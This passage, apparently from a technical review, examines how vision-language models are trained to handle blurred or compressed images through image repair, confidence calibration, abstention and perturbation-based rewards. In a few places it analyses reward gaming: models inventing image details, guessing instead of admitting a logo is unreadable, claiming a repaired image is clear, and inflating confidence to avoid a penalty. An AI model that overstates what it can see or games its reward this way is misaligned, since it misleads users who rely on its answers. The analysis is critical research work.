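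Tang and colleagues acknowledge the risk and list three kinds of invention: objects that were not there, wrong attributes such as a red car turned blue, and definite detail from ambiguous input, such as a sharp but fabricated number on an unreadable licence plate. To measure the harm, they compared the model's answers from the repaired image alone with its answers from the clean original.

| Model | Same answer | Right becomes wrong | Wrong becomes right | Both wrong, but different |
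|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 74.2% | 15.6% | 2.1% | 8.1% |
| Supervised stage only | 86.7% | 7.2% | 1.3% | 4.8% |
| Robust-U1 | 92.3% | 4.1% | 0.8% | 2.8% |

Training clearly made the repairs safer, but the 4.1% includes images that stayed too blurry to read and misses invented details that the question didn't ask about, so it doesn't measure how often the model invents details. R-Bench consists of natural photos and excludes screenshots, so it probably contains few small digits. Users would also want to know how often the repair spoils an answer that the model would have got right from the damaged image, but the comparison with clean originals cannot show this.

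In a survey with a similar gap, 25 participants judged Robust-U1's repairs more faithful than BAGEL's in 92% of comparisons. Because they saw only the damaged photo and the two repairs, they could judge which repair was more plausible but not whether it restored lost details correctly.

CLEAR's reinforcement learning does not compare the generated image with the original. Hao and colleagues see this as an advantage because the images scored better on three automatic measures of visual quality without the comparison. Those measures don't use the original image, so a sharp invented number would raise the score as much as a sharp real one. The answer reward can also reinforce invented details. If the generator draws 0.85 by luck and the answer is therefore right, training makes that kind of drawing more likely. This is the same mechanism as ROMA's reward poisoning, but in the image instead of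 the text.

Hao and colleagues tested whether the model uses what it generates. They replaced each generated latent with the latent of the damaged image itself and left everything else the same. Accuracy under hard corruption fell from 65.0% to 62.1%. Since the model generates an image for only 36% of these inputs, the loss on those questions is around 8 points, though part of it may come from giving the model a kind of input it never saw in training. The generated images therefore contribute to right answers on average, but the test does not show whether they recover detail or guess it well.

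The training texts also encourage the model to rely on its repairs. GPT-4.1 wrote CLEAR's reasoning with access to the clean image and the correct answer, under instructions to confirm that the damage was gone and to point to the details that had become visible. It did not have the generator's output, so the model learns to write that the restored image is clear whether or not it is. Robust-U1's third stage has a milder form of the problem, because GPT-4o also had the correct answers when it wrote the texts for that stage.

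One of CLEAR's published failures shows that the model can sometimes notice when its repair leaves a detail unreadable. Asked for the brand of a laptop in a heavily compressed photo, it generated a repair and wrote that the logo was still too small to read and could be Dell or HP. It then answered Dell, but the laptop was an HP. The reward explains the guess, because admitting that the logo is unreadable gets no reward from a grader who compares the answer with "HP", while a guess between two brands is right about half the time.

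## Teaching confidence to fall when the image is poor: RAC

When blur makes 0.85 and 0.65 indistinguishable, a model is most useful if it gives its best reading with low confidence or declines to answer, so that someone can check the original. Ranking-Aware Calibration (RAC), which Cui, Yang and Zhu published in May 2026, trains models to state lower confidence when the image is worse. It reduced calibration error in all three models they tested, but the published numbers suggest that the models became better calibrated on all images, not more sensitive to poor ones.

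### Why a reward for right answers ignores confidence

Under RAC, the model ends each rollout with its answer followed by a confidence between 0 and 1. If the model misreads the blurred label in two rollouts, with a confidence of 0.95 in one and 0.40 in the other, the ordinary reward is 0 for both. GRPO therefore gives them the same advantage, although the confident error is much more likely to mislead someone.

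The reward doesn't guide the confidence indirectly either. The model writes its confidence after its answer is fixed, so any number earns the same reward. Over many rollouts, the updates that raise or lower the confidence cancel out.

### Expected calibration error and the Brier score

A model is well calibrated if it is right about 70% of the time when it states a confidence of 0.7. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, measures the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps:

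$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\right|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$ and $N$ the total. The Brier score skips the bins and averages the squared error of each confidence $c_i$, where $a_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(c_i - a_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both ECE and Brier score. Suppose model A assigns a confidence of 0.9 to six answers, of which four are right, and 0.5 to four answers, of which one is right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.9 − 0.67 = 0.23 and 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, so its ECE is 0.6 × 0.23 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.24. Its Brier score is (4 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.81 + 4 × 0.25)/10 = 0.266.

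Model B also gets five of ten answers right but always states a confidence of 0.5. Its ECE of 0 and Brier score of 0.25 are both better than model A's, yet its confidence cannot help anyone decide which answers to check. A third measure, AUROC, shows how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Model A scores 0.70 and model B scores 0.50, the same as random guessing.

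### Confidence on damaged images without calibration training

Small models can behave much like model B. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) tested Qwen2-VL-2B on 100 food photos, each with four answer options and damaged in six ways. The model's average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in every condition. In severe low light, its accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, about the level of guessing, but its average stated confidence was still 0.87.

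The probabilities the model assigned to the words of its answers were more informative. Their AUROC was 0.92 on clean images and 0.96 under the strongest JPEG compression, but only 0.62 in severe low light. Temperature scaling, a common fix that sharpens or flattens all of a model's probabilities by one fixed setting, worsened ECE in severe low light from 0.650 to 0.756. Ferdous therefore recommends checking image quality before the image reaches the model. Word probabilities are also uninformative in some models. Erol found that those of Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave a constant confidence of about 0.999 on a set of everyday visual questions.

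Larger models, at least older ones, have the same problem. Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025), in *Know What You do Not Know*, tested GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus under noise, defocus blur and JPEG compression. Calibration error generally rose as the corruption became more severe, because accuracy fell faster than confidence, although the two question sets were small (36 and 29 questions). Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, found across 13 models that mild corruption sometimes raised accuracy while making confidence a worse guide to correctness, so measuring accuracy alone can miss the problem.

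### RAC's two losses

RAC adds two penalties to GRPO, and neither needs anyone to label how confident the model should be. The ranking loss compares a right rollout $i$ with a wrong rollout $j$ for the same question and image:

$$\ell^{\text{rank}}_{ij} = \max\left(0,\ m_{\text{rank}} - (c_i - c_j)\right)$$

The margin $m_{\text{rank}}$ is 0.05, so the penalty is zero when the right rollout's confidence is at least 0.05 higher than the wrong one's. If the right rollout's confidence is 0.7 and the wrong one's is 0.8, the penalty is 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15.

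The corruption loss compares two views. The model samples eight rollouts from the clean image and eight from a corrupted copy, and training pairs them in order. For pair $k$ and severity $s$, which runs from 0 to 1,

$$\ell^{\text{corr}}_{k} = \max\left(0,\ c^{(s)}_k - c^{(0)}_k + m_{\text{corr}} + \alpha s\right)$$

where $c^{(0)}_k$ is the confidence on the clean image and $c^{(s)}_k$ the confidence on the corrupted one. Cui, Yang and Zhu don't give their values for $m_{\text{corr}}$ and $\alpha$. With 0.05 and 0.2 as an illustration, the required gap at severity 0.4 is 0.13. Confidences of 0.90 on the clean chart and 0.85 on the blurred one then incur a penalty of 0.08. At severity 1.0 the required gap is 0.25, so the second confidence would have to fall to 0.65.

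Each rollout's penalties reduce its reward, with a weight of 0.2 for ranking and 0.3 for corruption. Another term rewards following the required output format. The table shows only the ranking penalty for four rollouts.

| Answer | Stated confidence | Ranking penalty | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.9 | 0 | 1.00 | +1.03 |
| Right | 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.97 | +0.97 |
| Wrong | 0.8 | 0.15 | −0.03 | −1.03 |
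| Wrong | 0.6 | 0 | 0.00 | −0.97 |

Ordinary GRPO would give +1 to both correct rollouts and −1 to both wrong ones. With RAC, training discourages the more confident error about 6% more strongly than the less confident one.

The effect can be far larger when all the rollouts are wrong. The ranking loss then has nothing to compare, but the corruption loss still applies. If four of eight wrong rollouts on the blurred chart have a penalty of 0.08, their rewards are −0.024 and the others' are 0. If these eight form their own group, the penalized rollouts get an advantage of −1 and the others +1, as with the small penalty that ruined a variant of NoisyRollout. Here the effect pushes the model away from confident failure, as the method intends.

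The corruption loss ignores whether the damage makes the question harder. Strong JPEG compression may leave a question about a dog as easy as before, but the loss still penalises the model for staying confident. The model can also avoid the penalty by raising its confidence on the clean image instead of lowering it on the corrupted one.

### Results

Cui, Yang and Zhu compared RAC with the GRPO-only models described earlier: Qwen2.5-VL with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and InternVL3.5-8B (listed in their appendix as InternVL2.5-8B). They used the same six multiple-choice tests, eight corruption types and five severities. The table gives averages over all severities, including clean images.

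| Training | Qwen 3B accuracy | Qwen 3B ECE | Qwen 7B accuracy | Qwen 7B ECE | InternVL accuracy | InternVL ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 51.4% | 0.329 | 62.6% | 0.330 | 43.8% | 0.359 |
| With corruption loss | 50.8% | 0.305 | 62.0% | 0.305 | 52.0% | 0.358 |
| With ranking loss | 54.4% | 0.340 | 65.6% | 0.340 | 55.7% | 0.336 |
| With both | 58.0% | 0.294 | 63.4% | 0.284 | 54.4% | 0.311 |

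For the 7-billion-parameter model, the two losses together lowered ECE from 0.323 to 0.270 on clean images and from 0.340 to 0.294 under severe corruption. Its average Brier score also improved, from 0.342 to 0.300.

In the Qwen models, the corruption loss lowered ECE by about 0.025 and accuracy by about half a point, while the ranking loss raised accuracy by 3 points but worsened ECE by about 0.010. In InternVL, by contrast, the corruption loss raised accuracy by 8 points and left ECE almost unchanged, while the ranking loss improved both.

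Cui, Yang and Zhu argue that accuracy improves because a model that must tell right rollouts from wrong ones also learns to reason better. It is not obvious how the reward would cause this, since each ranking penalty lowers the rewards of the right and wrong rollouts by the same amount, leaving the gap between them unchanged.

With the ranking loss, both Qwen models also differ from GRPO alone by exactly 3.0 points of accuracy, 0.010 of ECE and 0.010 of Brier score on clean, mildly corrupted and severely corrupted images alike. Eighteen separately measured values would almost never produce such uniform differences, so these rows may contain a mistake. The separate effect of the ranking loss needs replication before anyone relies on it.

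### Did confidence fall on the poor images?

ECE still rises with severity after RAC training. In the 7-billion-parameter model, it rose by 0.024 from clean to severe with both losses, compared with 0.017 under GRPO alone. Using both losses also made the rise larger in InternVL, but reduced it in the smaller Qwen model.

The results don't include average confidence, but it can be at most accuracy plus ECE, because ECE is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy. If the model is overconfident in every bin, average confidence equals this limit. For the 7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO alone, the limit is 0.953 on clean images and 0.958 under severe corruption. If this model always stated 0.953, its Brier score on clean images would be 0.337. The measured score is 0.335, so its confidence was probably almost constant.

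With both losses, the ceilings are 0.913 and 0.918. The model probably became about 4 points less confident on every image, not just the poor ones. It was also still far too confident, since it was right only about 64% of the time.

The test gave RAC little chance to show a larger effect, because accuracy under GRPO alone fell by only 1.2 points from clean to severe corruption, and a well-calibrated model would barely have lowered its confidence. One of the eight corruptions was fog, and *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (Fauzan and Surya, 2026) suggests that the fog may have been too thin to do much harm. The paper simulated fog by visibility in metres and estimated that all five ImageNet-C fog levels correspond to 55 to 110 metres. The five small models it tested lost half of their advantage over guessing only at 12 to 16 metres. At 2 metres their accuracy was at chance, yet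 four of them still stated average confidences between 0.61 and 1.00. Images that poor would be a better test of RAC.

Cui, Yang and Zhu also acknowledge that they have not tried open-ended questions. They trained only the confidence the model states, not its word probabilities. They motivate RAC with systems that use confidence to decide when to decline a question or pass it to another model, but they did not test whether such a system, or a person, makes better decisions with RAC's numbers.

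### Comparing confidence across questions

RAC's ranking loss compares rollouts only within one question, but a system that uses confidence usually applies one threshold to all questions. Suppose the model's stated confidence is 0.90 for a right answer and 0.80 for a wrong one on an easy chart, and 0.70 and 0.60 on a hard one. The ranking loss is zero for both charts, but a system with a threshold of 0.75 accepts the wrong answer on the easy chart and rejects the right answer on the hard one.

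Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026), in *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning*, addressed this for text-only models. Their method pools answers to many questions, finds the confidence threshold that keeps the error rate among accepted answers below a chosen level, and rewards the model when its confidence in an answer is on the correct side of that threshold. On mathematics questions, the share the model could answer with at most 5% errors rose to 42.4%, compared with 0.8% under a reward based on the Brier score.

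Cui, Yang and Zhu avoid absolute confidence targets in RAC because a label of right or wrong is not itself a probability. In theory, rewards based on such labels can still teach a model to state its confidence accurately. If a model is right with probability $p$ and states confidence $c$, its expected Brier penalty is $p(c-1)^2 + (1-p)c^2$, which is smallest at $c = p$. In practice, Rodriguez and Rohrbach found that such rewards push confidence towards 0 and 1, which leaves little variation for ranking.

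*VL-Calibration* (Xiao, Xu and Gan, 2026) nevertheless got good results from a Brier reward by adding a signal about the image. The model states one confidence for what it sees and another for its reasoning, and a harmonic mean combines them. If it is 0.2 sure of the label and 1.0 sure of the arithmetic, the result is 0.33, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.6. To estimate how sure the model should be of what it sees, training hides 80% of the image and measures how much the word probabilities change, since a large change means the model was using the image. Training combines the size of this change with how concentrated the probabilities are.

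In Qwen3-VL-4B, ECE fell from 0.421 to 0.098, compared with 0.167 for the best competing method. Splitting the confidence in two made almost no difference without the image signal. These tests used undamaged images, so the results can't be compared directly with RAC's. Xiao and colleagues also tested the extreme case by removing the images from a set of mathematics questions. The table shows average stated confidence.

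| Training | With the image | Without the image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.926 | 0.698 |
| Brier reward | 0.937 | 0.532 |
| VL-Calibration | 0.834 | 0.218 |

This is the clearest evidence that training can make confidence depend on the image. It doesn't show what happens when the image is present but blurred, which is harder to notice. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had earlier trained on that case more directly. In *Object-Level Verbalized Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language Models via Semantic Perturbation*, they added noise to the object in question and taught the model to state less confidence as the noise grew.

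### Declining to answer

Low confidence is useful only if it triggers some action, and the simplest is for the model to decline to answer. Commercial models rarely do so unprompted. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026) altered exam questions with images so that they had no determinable answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 1.2% of them and GPT-5 declined 4.9%. When the prompt spelled out consequences for wrong answers, these rates rose to 42% and 37%, while accuracy on answerable questions fell by 1.0 and 6.5 points. Both models are now more than a year old.

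With that stricter prompt, Claude declined 78.5% of questions that asked about something nonexistent or impossible, but only 43.3% of those with blurred, darkened or partly covered images and 26.2% of those with masked or cropped images. Madhusudhan and colleagues conclude that models try to recover an answer as long as some evidence remains.

The wording of the option to abstain also matters. When Fauzan and Surya offered "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide", the models chose it more often roughly as their accuracy fell. When the option was a plain "I don't know", one model was too late to start choosing it more often.

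The ordinary reward gives a model no reason to decline to answer, as CLEAR's guess at the laptop brand illustrates. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper on text-only models, instead gives +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and a chosen value $r$ for "I don't know". If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, it scores $2p - 1$ on average, so answering scores higher than declining only when $p > (1 + r)/2$. With $r = 0$, the model should decline whenever it is less than 50% sure.

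Rewarding only the final outcome may not teach a model to decline for the right reason when the image is ambiguous. In *HumblePRM* (2026), the base model did so on 48.7% of questions about such images, and a model trained on final outcomes did so on 48.3%. Rewarding individual reasoning steps raised the rate to 61.6%.

On documents, a model can respond more finely by leaving out only the characters it can't read. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing?*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO to transcribe clear characters, flag those that are damaged but recognisable, and leave a blank for the rest. The reward measures how closely each part of the output matches the reference. On damaged identity cards, receipts and similar documents, the model averaged 58.1%, compared with 30.2% for GPT-4o, and its scores on three ordinary text-reading tests changed by at most two points. The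 method needs a record of which characters are unreadable, and this is laborious to produce for real photos, though easy when a program adds the damage.

A model that learns to decline questions may also start declining ones it used to answer correctly. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) trains the model to maximise correct refusals while keeping the loss of previously correct answers below a fixed limit.

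## What robustness training costs on clean images

Training on corrupted images can raise or lower accuracy on clean ones, depending mostly on how strong the training signal is. In experiments that varied this strength, moderate settings usually raised clean accuracy by a point or two, while slightly stronger ones could erase the gain or make training fail. The main exception is the corruption loss in RAC, which often lowered clean accuracy even at the weight its developers chose.

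### Why robustness might cost accuracy

The best-known argument that robustness training lowers accuracy on clean images concerns deliberate attacks. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) imagined a classifier that must tell apart two classes, labelled +1 and −1. One strong feature matches the label 95% of the time, and many weak features are each only slightly correlated with it.

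Suppose an image has one strong feature that matches the label 95% of the time and 100 weak features, each averaging 0.3 times the label with a standard deviation of 1. The average of the weak features has the correct sign 99.9% of the time, so an accurate classifier should use them. But an attacker who can shift every feature by 0.6 can change the weak features' averages from 0.3 to −0.3 times the label, and the classifier is then almost always wrong. The strong feature keeps its sign under that shift, so a robust classifier has to rely on it alone and accept 95% accuracy on clean data. Tsipras and colleagues proved that in this setting, any classifier with 99% clean accuracy is right at most 19% of the time under attack.

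The argument depends on the attacker choosing each shift to mislead. If every weak feature moves by 0.6 in a random direction, the shifts mostly cancel, and the average still has the correct sign about 99.5% of the time. Blur and compression are less random, since they affect neighbouring pixels together, but they don't depend on the label. They mostly weaken fine detail instead of turning it into evidence for the wrong answer. A model can therefore use fine detail when it is present and rely on coarse shapes when it isn't, without having to give up accuracy on sharp images.

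Image classifiers gave an early sign that this works in practice. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2020) put each training photo through several random chains of simple changes, such as rotation, and blended the results with the original. It also penalised the classifier for predicting differently on the original and the blended copies, much as ROMA does for written answers. Errors fell substantially on ImageNet-C and slightly on clean ImageNet photos.

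AugMix classifiers name the main object in a photo, which usually stays recognisable after mild changes. The same changes can more easily make a small chart label unreadable. Li and colleagues found that training on heavily blurred geometry diagrams lowered clean accuracy by 1.0 to 10.7 points, depending on the kind of training. Experiments on vision-language models are therefore needed to find how much corruption a method can use before it lowers clean accuracy.

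### NoisyRollout: more noise helps until training breaks

NoisyRollout provides the most direct measurements, because Liu and colleagues used clean images to test the models trained at every noise level. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on geometry problems and varied only the starting strength of the noise, which then faded as usual during training. The table shows percent accuracy on the Geometry3K test questions and on the five outside tests.

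| Starting noise (steps) | Geometry3K | Average of five outside tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain GRPO) | 51.4 | 57.2 |
| 100 | 52.7 | 57.4 |
| 300 | 53.4 | 57.7 |
| 400 | 54.6 | 58.1 |
| 500 | 54.9 | 59.2 |
| 550 | 39.6 | 57.7 |
| 600 | Training diverged | Training diverged |

Up to 500 steps, accuracy rose with the noise in both columns, so the noise did not reduce accuracy on clean images. Up to 300 steps, the gains on the outside tests are no larger than the half-point spread between plain GRPO runs with different data orderings. The benefit is clearer from 400 steps on.

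At 550 steps, the average on the outside tests is still half a point above GRPO's, but the geometry score is almost 12 points below it. A developer who checked only the outside tests would have seen a slight decline and missed that the model had lost nearly everything it had learned about geometry.

The best level also depends on the training questions. Liu and colleagues repeated the sweep with 2,100 questions from MMK12, a broader set of school mathematics, and got these outside averages:

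| Starting noise (steps) | 0 | 300 | 400 | 450 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 57.9% | 58.5% | 58.3% | 59.4% | 58.7% |

Here the peak came at 450 steps. At 500, NoisyRollout scored 1.1 points below GRPO on MathVision, one of the five tests. This could be a small loss of accuracy on clean images that doesn't show in the average. It could equally be chance, since NoisyRollout's MathVision score ranged from 26.6% to 28.5% over four orderings of the geometry data.

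Liu and colleagues chose the noise level by comparing scores on the same tests they report, so their best score is probably slightly inflated. The narrow safety margin is a bigger practical problem. On the geometry data, the best setting was only 10% below the one that ruined the geometry score, and a developer with different images would have to run a new sweep to find the limit.

Another team, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), found a less even effect on clean images in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*. They trained the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B with and without NoisyRollout and compared nine scores. The average rose from 47.9% to 50.6%, but four of the nine scores fell, by 0.2 to 1.0 points. The score on MathVerse, a test of mathematics with diagrams, rose by 6.1 points, but the score on its vision-centred questions fell by 1.0. The gain therefore came entirely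 from the other questions, which is odd for a method meant to improve perception.

### RAC: a real cost at the chosen weight

In *Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning*, Cui, Yang and Zhu varied two kinds of strength, one of which was how severely the training images were corrupted. They trained five versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, each at one fixed severity from 0.2 to 1.0, and tested every version on clean images and at all five severities.

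The version trained at severity 0.2 had the highest accuracy and the best calibration. The versions trained at 0.6 or above had lower accuracy, and their calibration was worse at every test severity, including on clean images. Training on severe damage didn't help even on severely damaged test images. The accuracy comparison averages clean and corrupted test images, so only the calibration result shows that training on severe damage made the model worse on clean images.

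"Mild" is relative here, because severity 0.2 includes JPEG compression at quality 25, close to the quality of 20 that Saxena and colleagues used as their strongest setting.

The severity sweep also changes two things at once. RAC requires a larger drop in confidence for more severe damage, so a version trained at severity 1.0 gets both worse images and a larger required drop on every pair. Varying the damage while keeping the required drop fixed would show which of the two causes the harm.

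The other sweep varied the weight of the corruption loss, which penalises a model for staying confident on a corrupted image. The reported accuracies are averages over clean, mildly corrupted and severely corrupted images, so two thirds of each figure comes from corrupted images. Accuracy was 65.6% without the corruption loss, 63.4% at the weight of 0.3 that Cui, Yang and Zhu chose, and 58.9% at 0.4. Calibration was much better at 0.3 than without the loss, but got worse again at 0.4.

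Clean accuracy almost certainly fell at a weight of 0.4 too. If it had stayed at the 64.3% measured at 0.3, the mild and severe scores would have to average 56.2%, 8 points below clean, but no model in the main results lost more than 2.7 points between clean and severe images. If the gap stayed at its usual size, clean accuracy was about 60%, 3 points below GRPO alone.

The clean cost at the chosen weight can be read from the main results. The table gives accuracy in percent on clean images only.

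| Training | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 52.7 | 63.0 | 43.7 |
| With corruption loss | 51.9 | 62.3 | 52.9 |
| With ranking loss | 55.7 | 66.0 | 56.6 |
| With both | 59.0 | 64.3 | 55.2 |

Adding the corruption loss to GRPO, with or without the ranking loss, lowered clean accuracy by 0.7 to 1.7 points in four of six comparisons and raised it by 3.3 and 9.2 points in the other two. The full method, RAC, still beat GRPO on clean images in all three models, so a developer who adopts all of it need not expect clean accuracy to fall. But the ranking loss seems to offset the drop in accuracy from the corruption loss, and the ranking results for the two Qwen models are the ones with the suspiciously uniform differences.

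A confidence penalty can lower accuracy because GRPO gives each answer a single advantage that applies to all its words. When all eight answers to a question are right, ordinary GRPO does not update the model on that question. With the penalty, the more confident right answers get a negative advantage, and training makes all their words less probable, including the correct reasoning.

The 4.5-point drop between weights of 0.3 and 0.4 is steep for such a small change, and some of it may be chance. Cui, Yang and Zhu report about 40 training runs for the whole project, including exploratory ones, which leaves few runs for repeating each setting.

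### ROMA: small weights and three copies

In its sweeps, ROMA performed best with a weight of 0.10 on both the invariance penalty and the extra policy-gradient term, and with three corrupted copies per image. These best settings alone don't show how much clean accuracy robustness training loses, which requires measuring clean accuracy at each setting. At the chosen settings, ROMA scored within 0.2 points of plain GRPO on clean images.

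Adding copies also makes the corruption stronger, because ROMA trains on whichever copy disturbs the model most. Suppose each copy's severity is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and the most severe copy is always the most disturbing. The expected severity of the copy used in training is then $K/(K+1)$ for $K$ copies, or 0.50 with one copy, 0.75 with three and 0.89 with eight. Adding copies therefore increases variety but also shifts training towards images in which the answer may no longer be legible.

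### Why moderate damage helps and heavy damage hurts

GRPO learns from a question only when some rollouts succeed and others fail. If the model answers correctly with probability $p$, the chance that a group of eight rollouts is mixed is

$$1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8$$

When the model reads a clean chart correctly 95% of the time, only 34% of groups are mixed, meaning they contain both right and wrong answers, so the model learns nothing from most of them. Moderate noise that lowers its accuracy $p$ to 0.60 raises the mixed share to 98%, but heavy damage that lowers $p$ to 0.02 leaves only 15% mixed. Moderate damage therefore makes easy questions useful for training, which can improve clean accuracy as well, while heavy damage makes them nearly impossible to answer.

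This fits NoisyRollout, whose training questions have free-form answers and whose rollouts nearly all failed when the noise was too strong. RAC's questions are multiple-choice, so lucky guesses leave most groups with both right and wrong answers even when the model can't see anything in the image. Heavy image damage therefore leaves little training signal with free-form questions and a noisy one with multiple-choice questions.

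Both problems start when the damage hides the answer, and the point where that happens varies by question. A single noise level or severity for the whole training set will be too weak for some questions and too strong for others. This may explain the narrow peaks, although none of the sweeps tested it.

### Rewarding change instead of punishing it

ROMA penalises a model whose answer becomes less probable when the image is corrupted. Wang and colleagues reward almost the opposite behaviour. They examined 200 wrong answers from a GRPO-trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B and attributed 67% of them to misreading the image, not to faulty reasoning or arithmetic. They argue that GRPO does not reward a model for basing its answer on the image.

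Their method, PAPO, hides a large share of the image, typically 60% of its patches chosen at random. It then uses teacher forcing to compare the probability of the model's own answer with the full image and with the masked one, $I_{\text{mask}}$. The objective adds the difference as a reward:

$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{PAPO}} = \mathcal{J}_{\text{GRPO}} + \gamma\, D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta(o\mid I,q)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(o\mid I_{\text{mask}},q)\right)$$

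Here $\gamma$ sets the strength of the reward. If an answer is just as probable when most of the image is missing, the model probably got it from the text of the question, so PAPO gives the answer none of this reward.

On ordinary images, PAPO raised the average of the nine scores from 47.9% to 49.9% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and from 58.8% to 61.7% for the 7-billion-parameter model. About 60% of the larger model's gain came from one counting test, where its score rose from 73.9% to 89.8%. Counting objects requires the picture, so such a reward should help most there.

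PAPO has its own breaking point. For the smaller model, the average depended on $\gamma$ as follows, again on ordinary images:

| Weight $\gamma$ | 0 (GRPO) | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 47.9% | 48.6% | 49.3% | 49.9% | 34.4% |

At a weight of 0.04, the training collapsed. KL divergence has no upper limit, so the model can keep earning reward by making its answer less probable on the masked image, long after it has shown that it uses the picture. For a word the model is sure of, each halving of that probability adds 0.69 to the divergence. Wang and colleagues found that a collapsed 7-billion-parameter model wrote words unrelated to the question. Even at 0.02, that model collapsed until they added a term that keeps its word choices from becoming too random on both the full and the masked image.

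Hiding more of the image also helped only up to a point. With $\gamma$ at 0.01, the average fell from 49.3% with 60% of the patches hidden to 48.9% with 80% and 48.5% with an entirely black image. Wang and colleagues think a black image teaches the model to respond to whether a picture is present, regardless of its content.

### When an answer should change

PAPO and ROMA both have good reasons, and they conflict only if one rule has to cover every altered image. What matters is whether the evidence for the answer survives. Take a blurred bar chart and three questions about it:

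| Question | Evidence after the blur | What the answer's probability should do |
|---|---|---|
| Which bar is tallest? | Still visible | Stay about the same |
| What number is on the axis label? | Gone | Fall |
| The text gives both values. What is their sum? | In the text | Stay the same, even with no image |

ROMA's penalty suits the questions about the tallest bar and the sum, but on the label question it trains the model to stay confident in digits it can no longer read. PAPO's reward is appropriate for the label, but it would train the model to become unsure of a sum it can compute from the text.

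Wang and colleagues reduce the conflict by hiding patches instead of adding noise, because even strong pixel noise tends to leave the content recognisable. They also attached images of pure noise to text-only questions, where the image should not matter. PAPO did about as well as GRPO or better, so it had not learned to depend on whatever image was present.

*Thinking with Deltas* introduces DVRP, which makes two altered copies of each image, one masked and one mildly perturbed. A single training objective pushes the model's output on the masked copy away from its output on the original, and pulls its output on the perturbed copy towards the original output. *SIVA-RL* lists published scores on six sets of mathematics questions, where DVRP averaged 55.6% against PAPO's 53.5% with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, and 65.1% against 63.7% with the 7-billion-parameter version. These scores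 are on ordinary images, so training for stability did not visibly reduce clean accuracy. However, the two teams trained their models separately, and other differences in training may explain part of the gap.

DVRP still decides by the type of alteration, which is an unreliable guide to whether the evidence survives. SIVA-RL tested this on 1,800 test questions, 906 of which the model answered correctly with the clean image. Of those 906 answers, 32.2% stayed right when the image was replaced with a black one, 37.1% after random masking, and 38.2% after patches were swapped within the image. A rule that always rewards change after masking would therefore push the model the wrong way on many of the questions it still answered correctly.

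SIVA-RL trains for either sensitivity or stability on each question, depending on how altering the image affected the answer, and leaves out ambiguous cases. With randomly masked images and the 3-billion-parameter model, clean accuracy averaged 49.9% across nine scores when training always rewarded change, and 51.1% when the questions were sorted by effect. In a separate experiment with swapped patches, the average was 52.6% when the method trained only for sensitivity to the image, and 53.9% when it also trained for stability on questions where the answer had held up. These gains of about one point are reported without error ranges, and the tests don't include blurred or compressed images, so the results show that the extra training didn't harm clean accuracy, but not how much robustness it added.

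Sorting image changes by their effect on the answer doesn't show why an answer stayed right, as SIVA-RL acknowledges. The change may have missed the relevant part of the image, the evidence may also appear elsewhere, or the model may never have used the image. In the last case, training for stability reinforces answering without the image, which PAPO was designed to correct. After a blur, a model may correctly answer "which bar is tallest?" from the visible outline or by guessing that the last bar is usually the tallest, and it receives the same reward either way.
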